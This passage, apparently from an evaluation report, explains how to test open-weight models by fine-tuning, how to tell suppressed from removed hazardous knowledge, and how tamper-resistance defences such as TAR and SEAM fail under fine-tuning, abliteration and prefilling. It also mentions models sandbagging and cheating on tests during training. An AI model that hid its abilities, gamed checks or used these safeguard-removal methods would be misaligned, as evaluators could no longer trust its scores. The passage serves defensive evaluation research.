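AISI does not list fine-tuning among the techniques in its elicitation protocol, but most of the protocol's rules also apply to it. These include choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study, preventing test data from leaking into training, and reporting failed experiments as well as successful ones.

OpenAI's hacking experiment separated its tasks well. The researchers trained the model on the easier challenges, used a different set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

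AISI's protocol also covers differences between training and test tasks. OpenAI trained on easier challenges than it tested on, so the gain may have been small because what the model learned did not carry over to harder problems. An attacker who wanted professional-level skill would train on professional-level challenges. An evaluator could imitate this by training on half of the hard challenges and testing on the other half, though the smaller test would have a wider margin of error. Splitting the challenges by competition would be safer than splitting them at random, because challenges from the same competition may share tricks.

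Test answers can leak to the model through its pretraining data, its fine-tuning data or a website it visits during the test. OpenAI used o3 to list websites with solutions to its hacking challenges, then blocked those sites and nearly every page that named a challenge or contained its answer. If evaluators make training questions by inserting errors into procedures from the internet, the same procedures could appear in a test such as ProtocolQA. Evaluators should compare the training questions with the test questions and also test the model on unpublished ones. If training adds 15 points on public questions and only 3 on equally difficult private ones, much of the public gain probably comes from familiarity with the test.

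Reinforcement learning makes cheating a greater concern because it strengthens any behavior that earns a high score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes search for answers online, disable the checks on their work or find solution files left in the test environment. If this happens during training, the model may learn to cheat rather than to hack. Software can search the transcripts for signs of cheating, but people should check a sample to see whether the software is reliable.

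A fair comparison between models requires equal effort but not identical settings. The network recommends scoring all models the same way but letting prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find the most each can do. In fine-tuning, each model should get a similar number of training runs and similar amounts of computing power and staff time. If that costs too much, the evaluator could train only the strongest rival, which usually matters most in deciding whether a new release adds any danger.

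Evaluators should also save copies of the model during training so that they can plot its score against the number of training examples, computing time or cost. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites research on how fast safeguards weaken as attackers use more time, data and effort, which it treats as an open question.

The network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. This would save the next team from repeating the same mistakes, though for dangerous skills evaluators may have to restrict who can read the record.

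### Later open-weight releases

The comparison with o3 is now mainly of historical interest. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that by April 2026, Anthropic had reported that a closed model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones suggests that open-weight models have advanced too.

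That progress could change the results of fine-tuning for hacking. Reinforcement learning on the cyber ranges would have given gpt-oss almost nothing to learn from, because it never solved them unaided. If a model succeeds one time in ten, training can reinforce those successes, so evaluators should not assume that training would add as little to a 2026 model as it did to gpt-oss.

Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst-case capabilities of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small before releasing them in July 2026. This was in addition to its own safety tests and reviews by four outside organisations. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions tests of versions with their refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

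At least two developers have therefore tested fine-tuned versions before an open release. The Inkling study used a different model from OpenAI's, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's figures. Other releases have had more ordinary tests. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers later open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy. It presents baseline safety evaluations and compares the results with those of the underlying gpt-oss models.

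The British and American governments' published assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 report no fine-tuning, though either government may have done some without publishing it.

### Why a weaker training system finds less

An evaluator who downloads a model gets its weights but not the system that trained it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own software and data, and its team consulted colleagues about the best settings. A government team has to find good settings by trial and error. Adjusting the weights too much at each step can damage the model's reasoning, and adjusting them too little may use up the budget before the model has learned much. Either mistake produces a low score that evaluators could misread as a limit of the model.

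Hardware can also restrict the search. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and just running it at full precision takes about 2 terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 Nvidia H200 processors. A common method of training every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight. For Inkling, that is nearly 16 terabytes, which would fill more than 100 H200s, whereas training low-rank adapters needs far less memory.

A compressed copy of Inkling runs on 8 H200s. Compression can lower a model's performance, so the evaluator should first compare the compressed and full versions on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the cost and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced attackers. Those costs also prevent a modestly funded evaluator from imitating such attackers well.

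Good training data may depend on access to a stronger model. OpenAI used o3 to create flawed laboratory procedures and an internal model to write solutions to hacking challenges. An evaluator could use a closed model for this, but might need a helpful-only version if the public one refuses.

The effect of a weak training system also depends on how thoroughly the developer trained the model. Wallace and colleagues did not expect a dramatic improvement in gpt-oss's general ability, because it had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. A model with less post-training has more room to improve, so the gap between a skilled team's results and a weak team's could be larger.

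Evaluators can test their own skill by trying to reproduce an improvement that a developer has already achieved. DeepSeek's update of R1, for example, raised its Cybench score from 16.7% to 35.5%. If a government team trained the original R1 for hacking and reached only 22%, it would have reproduced just over a quarter of that gain. DeepSeek may have spent far more on its update, so the team should also compare budgets. Even so, the shortfall would be a good reason not to feel reassured about well-funded attackers if the team then got a low score with a new model.

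If the team cannot close that gap, it can ask the developer to train the model using the team's design, or bring in engineers who have trained similar models. Until the gap is closed, the team should report its score as the result achieved with its own budget and skill. The score may be a fair estimate of what a small group of attackers could achieve, but an organisation with better engineers could probably get a higher score from the same weights.

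## Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model that no longer refuses may still fail a test of hazardous knowledge because it never learned the material, because its developer tried to remove the knowledge through unlearning, or because it has the knowledge but deliberately underperforms.

Why a model fails a task affects how hard it is for an attacker with the weights to make it succeed. The attacker has to find missing material before the model can learn it, but a few examples may bring back suppressed knowledge, including facts the attacker never had. A model that is holding back may need only one good example or the right prompt. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and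 more predictable.

Whether training taught a model new knowledge or recovered knowledge it already had matters to a worst-case estimate, because a test samples only part of a field. A model that recovered its knowledge probably knows far more than the test covered. The distinction makes no difference for the questions on the test itself, since a model that reaches a dangerous score after $100 of training is dangerous at $100 either way.

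### What WMDP measures

Most of the research uses WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because developers and governments kept their own tests private. That paper describes 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, while *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

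A public test of dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the experts wrote questions about material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also kept 122 biology questions out of the public test because they were too sensitive, and used them as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones, although a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

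A high WMDP score is still weak evidence of practical ability. Li and colleagues note that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognises an answer, whereas an attacker needs it to produce one. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, with a specially optimised prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions. It got 26.3% right when it had to write out the answers.

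Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer such questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference fails if the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it.

### Fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method that shifts the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction associated with being a novice and keeps its activations on other text steady. The method lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained to predict the answers from the model's activations did little better than chance.

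Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes this model on biology texts and its score climbs back to 60%. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it from the texts. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy can start at the same level and rise in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened.

Leaving the tested facts out of the training set doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn patterns in the questions that help it guess. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with questions about 200 fictitious authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before anyone had invented those authors, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, even though it could not have known the answers, so the questions evidently contained such patterns. If correct options tended to be longer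 than wrong ones, for example, a model could learn to pick the longest.

Even a prompt might add knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered much of an unlearned model's biology score with an optimised prompt of 100 tokens. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to store the answers to 55% of the biology questions. Those answers would therefore fit, but Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompt on only six questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to the other 1,267.

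### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should give no clue as to which year is right. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

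where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) is the set of weights after unlearning, and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five equal parts. After making the model unlearn all the facts, they retrain it on four parts (628 questions) and test it on the fifth (157 questions). Retraining may teach the model the 628 answers, but a large improvement on the other 157 has to come mostly from knowledge already in the weights.

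"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. The models unlearned the facts as ordinary prose and were retrained on multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on repeating the same wording. After retraining, they reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining.

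That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on a four-option test, 88% of that is about 57%. Guessing would give 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 32 of the 40 points above chance, or about 80%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there. Stronger unlearning did not remove it either. In one experiment, it lowered accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep, yet the score on the unlearned dates was still high after retraining.

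Deeb and Roger also tested whether their method would work if a model hid facts selectively. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Recovery also depends on how the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough when a developer demonstrates it on newly taught facts than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

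The training questions should resemble the test questions in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on sentences with the same structure but about different people or things brought back unlearned answers, while training on text about the same topic in a different format did not. Evaluators who train a model on biology textbooks and test it with short questions may therefore miss knowledge it still has.

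This approach works better for facts than for skills. A model trained on some programming problems should get better at others even if it had no hidden ability, so improvement on the problems left out of training is weak evidence of hidden ability.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

To measure how much the training itself teaches, evaluators can give the same training to a model that never saw the material. When Deeb and Roger did this with random birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on questions left out of the training, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On Feng and colleagues' questions about fictitious authors, such a model improved too much for a rise in score to be good evidence of hidden knowledge.

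The ideal comparison for hazardous knowledge would be the same model pretrained again without the hazardous texts. Deeb and Roger consider this impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines "true forgetting" as matching such a model and finds that no existing method reliably achieves it. Most methods only suppress the model's answers.

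Evaluators therefore need substitutes. They can write invented facts in the same form as the real questions, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Since no model can know invented facts, any improvement on the untrained ones comes from learning the form of the test. Real findings published after the model's training data ended would serve the same purpose. A developer that filters hazardous texts out of pretraining could also supply a small filtered model for comparison. However, AISI reported in October 2026 that the effects of such filtering in protein models do not necessarily last under fine-tuning.

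In small experiments, a network that starts with random weights can also serve as a control. It would be a poor control for a large language model, because it would have to learn the language as well as the facts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then went through fine-tuning that left out some of its rules. For a while, the networks could relearn several levels of suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but they lost this advantage after long enough fine-tuning. Knowledge can apparently be hidden at first and largely lost later, so evaluators should not assume that a result for one unlearned model applies to another that had more training.

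### A worked example

The invented figures below show how the two controls work together. An evaluator has 800 independent four-option questions about a hazardous subject. Models R and S both do little better than guessing, and their developers say they have removed the knowledge. The evaluator trains each model on 400 of the questions and tests it on all 800. The evaluator also gives the same training to a similar model whose earlier training did not include the material.

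| Model (invented figures) | Score before training | After, on the 400 training questions | After, on the other 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 28% | 95% | 66% |
| S | 28% | 94% | 43% |
| Control | 27% | 94% | 41% |

The scores on the training questions are useless here because all three models have learned the answers. On the other 400 questions, the control rose from 27% to 41%, which shows that training helps a model guess even when it doesn't know the subject. R scored 25 points higher than the control, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The training cannot explain that difference, so R must already have had some of the knowledge.

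The evaluator can also estimate how much. Let *s* be a model's score on the questions left out, *c* the control's score, and *k* the share of answers the model knows. If it guesses the rest as well as the control does, then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

This is 0.25 / 0.59, or about 42%, for R and 0.02 / 0.59, or about 3%, for S. The result for S is well within the margin of error. Nearly all of S's rise from 28% to 43% comes from learning how to guess, though without the control it would have looked like a partial recovery.

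R's developer has probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and anyone with the weights could recover it by training the model on some related questions. S may lack the knowledge, or it may hide the knowledge in a way that this training didn't undo, so the evaluator should try other kinds of training before accepting the developer's claim.

### How few examples bring the knowledge back

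A third control is to count the fine-tuning examples, since a handful cannot teach a model a whole field. Łucki and colleagues studied a version of Zephyr trained with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. RMU had cut the model's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten examples from a set that excluded the hazardous knowledge raised the score to 61.6%.

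They also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning on ten examples brought its score back to 57.0%, so RMU gave slightly less protection than refusal training. Another unlearning method gave slightly more protection than either, with the score reaching 52.7% after ten examples. Removing certain directions from the RMU model's activations, much as abliteration does, restored its full score without changing the weights.

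Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, then attacked 65 versions of the model in 11 ways, five through prompts and six by changing its weights or activations. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The table shows biology scores for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

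| Version | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations | Conversation score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

With six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning well, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

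Che and colleagues' stronger fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, some of them from the collection behind the WMDP questions, so the attacks could have taught the model some answers. But even if each of 128 examples contained the answer to a different question, they would cover only 10% of the biology test. The RMU version gained 31 points and the ELM version gained 47. Teaching can therefore explain only a small part of the recovery, unless the papers also taught the model general principles that apply to other questions.

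In the same study, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. It did at least as well as private prompt attacks from AISI, which most of the researchers had not seen, on 60 of the 65. An evaluator with access to a closed model's weights can thus use a short fine-tuning run to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, if larger models behave like Llama 3 8B.

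Counting examples is a crude way to measure teaching, since one long solution can contain more information than a hundred multiple-choice answers. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the information in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a more surprising answer costs more. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σ −log₂ *p*ᵢ₋₁(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) − *nL*.

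The sum is the model's total loss on the *n* training answers, with each loss measured just before the model trains on that answer. *L* is the model's average loss on answers to new questions after training. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has learned from the training answers.

Suppose two models begin by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training reduces the loss of both to 0.5 bits. The first model trains on 10 examples and the second on 1,000, and both average a loss of 1.1 bits per answer during training. The EDL is 10 × (1.1 − 0.5) = 6 bits for the first model and 600 bits for the second. Six bits can specify the answers to only three four-option questions, so if the first model can now answer hundreds of questions about unrelated facts, it must have known most of those facts already. The second model may have learned much more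 from its training, although both have the same final accuracy.

A low EDL is less conclusive when one rule connects all the answers, because a single example can reveal the rule. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models learn the answer format early in training, and this can look like a sudden gain in ability. Feng and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion in a different way, and want evaluators to disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model.

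An evaluator who has a model's weights from before and after unlearning can also check whether fine-tuning reverses the changes that unlearning made. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) did this in networks trained on simple logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored erased ones, mostly by reversing the weight changes that had erased them. Such a reversal is good evidence that the knowledge had been hidden, but evaluators could check a commercial model this way only if the developer supplied the earlier version.

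### Models with a known hidden ability

These controls can find hidden knowledge only if the fine-tuning is good enough to bring it out. Researchers test this with password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password.

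Training on one good solution often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, but training on a subject that the researchers had never locked restored much less performance. Evaluators should therefore train on the kind of task where they suspect a hidden ability.

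The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on a weaker model's solutions often left the locked model well below its real ability, however many solutions the researchers used. This is a problem for testing models that may know more than the experts who write the examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs no written solutions, recovered most of the programming ability. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely got an answer right.

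Abilities that researchers deliberately hide in a model may be easier to recover than abilities that are hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models needed two to four times as much data to unlock if they had learned to hide an ability during their original training rather than afterwards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an AISI-led study, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on the tested task restored the performance of models built to underperform. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

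Evaluators can use a password-locked model to check whether their training recovers hidden abilities. Before testing a suspect model, they could lock a known ability in a similar model and apply the training they plan to use. If the training doesn't restore that ability, its failure to improve the suspect model would be very little evidence that the suspect model lacks the knowledge.

### When nothing comes back

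Even a good training method can miss hidden knowledge. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model that had memorised a secret and then had its weights edited to suppress it. A classifier that read the edited model's activations still detected the secret perfectly, but fine-tuning did not reveal it. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text, the edited model assigned the secret a probability below 0.3%, and a network with random weights stayed below 1.6%, so by that comparison the secret was gone.

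Classifiers can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Li and colleagues' classifiers found almost no hazardous knowledge in their unlearned models, and the RMU version of Zephyr resisted similar methods, yet fine-tuning it on ten examples restored most of its score. Evaluators should therefore use both fine-tuning and measurements of internal activity, and should not treat a negative result from either as decisive.

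The wording of test questions can also hide knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with ones that require the model to connect several facts. For five unlearning methods, most models revealed more of the supposedly erased knowledge on the indirect questions. A developer may have trained a model not to answer "Who discovered this?", but the model may still use the discoverer's identity to answer a different question. An evaluator who asks only direct questions would miss this remaining knowledge.

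If none of these methods recovers the knowledge, evaluators should report how many training examples they used, what form the examples took, and whether the same training worked on a model known to have a hidden ability. This evidence supports a claim that a particular amount of effort failed to recover the knowledge, but not that the model lacks it.

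## Testing how much tampering a safeguard survives

Most unlearning methods only hide knowledge, and a short fine-tuning run can bring it back. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs safeguards that are harder to undo. An evaluator can test a developer's claim to have such safeguards by attacking a copy of the model and recording how much effort it takes to restore the blocked ability. That effort is a measure of the model's tamper resistance.

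### Steps, data and money

Researchers usually measure tampering effort in training steps, each of which updates the weights once, using a batch of examples. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because batch sizes differ. In the main study of protein models described below, each step covered eight times as many tokens as in the main study of language models, so 1,250 steps on a protein model processed as much data as 10,000 on a language model.

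Counting tokens avoids this problem, but each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs (12.6 billion billion operations). That costs about $40 at late-2026 prices.

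Money is the most useful unit for a government because the government can compare it with what attackers can afford. Evaluators should also report the number of operations, because computing gets cheaper. The computing cost excludes data and staff, which may cost far more. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates the computing cost as the price of a step multiplied by the number of steps. A larger model makes each step more expensive, but for most safeguards nobody knows whether it also increases the number of steps.

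### A curve of recovery against cost

A pass-or-fail test checks the model after one fixed amount of training. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out that a model that stays safe for 400 training steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. A test at step 500 would fail both models, and a test at step 40 would pass both. Repeated measurements during the training would show the difference.

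To put different safeguards on one scale, the evaluator can calculate the share of the blocked ability that has returned:

*R*(*c*) = (*S*(*c*) − *S*₀) / (*U*(*c*) − *S*₀).

Here *S*₀ is the protected model's score before the attack, *S*(*c*) is the best score the evaluator reached by spending *c* or less, and *U*(*c*) is the score the same model reaches without the safeguard after the same training. Suppose the protected model starts at 27% and reaches 35% for $10 and 60% for $100, while the unprotected model scores 67% in both cases. The attacker has recovered 20% of the ability for $10 and about 83% for $100. A government worried about attackers with $1,000 would learn that the safeguard would hardly hinder those attackers, whereas a test limited to $10 would have suggested that it worked.

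The evaluator also needs a curve for general ability, because a model that can no longer write sentences is no use to an attacker. Dahlgren and Muhamed combine the two measurements by multiplying safety, defined as the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, by average accuracy on three general tests at each checkpoint. The model's score is the area under the resulting curve.

Their results show why the two curves should also appear separately. The two highest scores, 0.358 and 0.334, went to small models with no special defence. A model that never knew much biology gets a high safety score, even if an attacker could easily teach it more. The multiplication also penalises a defence that makes the model collapse under attack, although some defences aim for that. With 100 questions per test, small differences mean little, such as the one between 0.321 for a defended version of Llama 3 8B and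 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the defence that badly damaged Llama 3 8B in Che and colleagues' comparison, prepares a model by rehearsing attacks on it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first applied an ordinary unlearning method to that model and then trained it for 750 more rounds. Each round simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for up to 64 steps, and measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked version will do worse. In symbols, it looks for weights *θ* that minimise

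*λ*₁ · E[*L*ₐ(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *L*ᵣ(*θ*).

The first term is the average danger remaining after a simulated attack. The second keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were, and the two *λ*s set the balance between them. It would take a lot of computation to find exactly how a change in the starting weights alters the outcome of an attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates which adjustment would make the attacked model less dangerous and applies that adjustment to the original.

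How well the method works depends largely on how it measures danger. The researchers had more success training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over many possible next tokens, which turns its text on hazardous subjects into noise, than making the attacker's training loss as high as possible. Raising the loss disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

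The table shows accuracy on WMDP, averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The last column shows how much TAR lowered scores on general knowledge before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 12.6 points |
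| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 7.5 points |

On average, the attacks recovered only about 17% of the biology knowledge that TAR had blocked. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR-trained model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against low-rank adapters, which are among the cheapest and most common ways to fine-tune a model.

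### SEAM: making the attack damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an attacker will fine-tune the model and try to make the result worthless. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in weight space that raises a model's loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise their cosine similarity,

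*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ / (‖*g*ₐ‖ ‖*g*ᵦ‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by about −*η*(*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ). When the two gradients oppose each other, this number is positive, so every step that teaches the model harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

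A few fine-tuning steps might not damage the model enough, so SEAM also makes the harmful answers very unlikely at the start. The attacker then needs more steps, which do more damage. A third part of the objective trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep it stable.

Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Customers could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. Under the strongest attack, its general score fell below 30%, which is close to random guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rose above 10% while its general score stayed above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main comparison achieved this.

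In a separate experiment, one attack narrowly crossed that line. The researchers trained SEAM on half of the harm categories and attacked it with examples from the other half. The mildest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still helped. Under stronger attacks, harmfulness fell to 1.5% and then to zero. The general score declined more gradually, from 47.7% to 33.7%, and only the strongest attack pushed it below 30%.

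Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. This is a limited deterrent, because an attacker who loses one copy and the price of a training run can start again from the original file with a different method. The researchers tried several attacks adapted to SEAM, including one that also trained on harmless tasks, and reported that SEAM withstood them. They leave open whether an attack designed to preserve the model's abilities would succeed, and whether SEAM works on very large models.

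### One attack, run once

A defence can look durable because the evaluator attacked it badly. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the developers' tests of TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack the defences were meant to withstand.

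Repeating an attack was sometimes enough to defeat the defence. Fine-tuning usually presents the examples in random order, but the original RepNoise tests had used the same order every time. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in different orders. In two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, the developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In its best of five runs, each of the three raised the score above 60%. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported their results accurately but had run too few attacks.

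The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how often the attack works. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a single run fails 80% of the time and five runs all fail 33% of the time. The evaluator needs 14 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. If the attack takes little compute, an attacker can repeat it just as often and keep the best result.

Small changes in the attack's settings mattered too. Attacks became more reliable when the researchers switched to a widely used training program. When TAR worked, it caused enormous adjustments in the first few steps of an attack, which probably wrecked the model. Starting with smaller adjustments avoided the problem and recovered most of the biology score. An evaluator who had tried only the standard settings would have concluded that TAR removed knowledge, when it had mainly made training unstable. Fine-tuning on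 the harmless texts that TAR was supposed to preserve also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, which would be very unlikely if TAR had removed it.

Averages can hide such failures. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the TAR paper, which claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps (the later version claims hundreds) and reported an average over 28 attacks. For biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used low-rank adapters, and both broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%, the average is below 31%. An attacker will choose one of the two that work, so a security test should report the result of the strongest attack and give the average only as context.

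The question format can also hide a safeguard's failure. TAR's first public model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, which counts the letter the model rates most likely as its answer. The score rose above 45%, with no change to the weights, when researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and people or another model picked out the answers from its replies. A second version fixed this weakness but often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

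Evaluators can miss damage to a model's general ability if they check it with only one test. TAR lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 65.7% to about 55%, which some developers might accept. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics that requires written solutions, the score fell from 74.4% to 1.5% for the first version and 4.8% for the second. Both versions also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. A developer can make any model tamper-resistant by filling it with noise, so evaluators should measure how much a safeguard degrades ordinary use before calling it strong.

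Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover explosives or an attack lasting a whole weekend. Anyone who claims that a model's safeguard is durable should likewise state which tools and how much effort the claim covers.

### Attacks that need no training

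TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks that involve no training. The first, abliteration, deletes a direction associated with refusal. In the second, prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there.

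The researchers made their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 13% to 85% against the undefended model. Prefilling alone had much less effect on models of this size, though it worked better on some small ones.

SEAM's trap probably failed because abliteration didn't trigger it. The trap damages a model when training moves its weights along the gradient on harmful examples, and abliteration changes the weights without following that gradient. The SEAM model's general knowledge score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after abliteration, so an attacker could remove most of its refusals and keep a working model.

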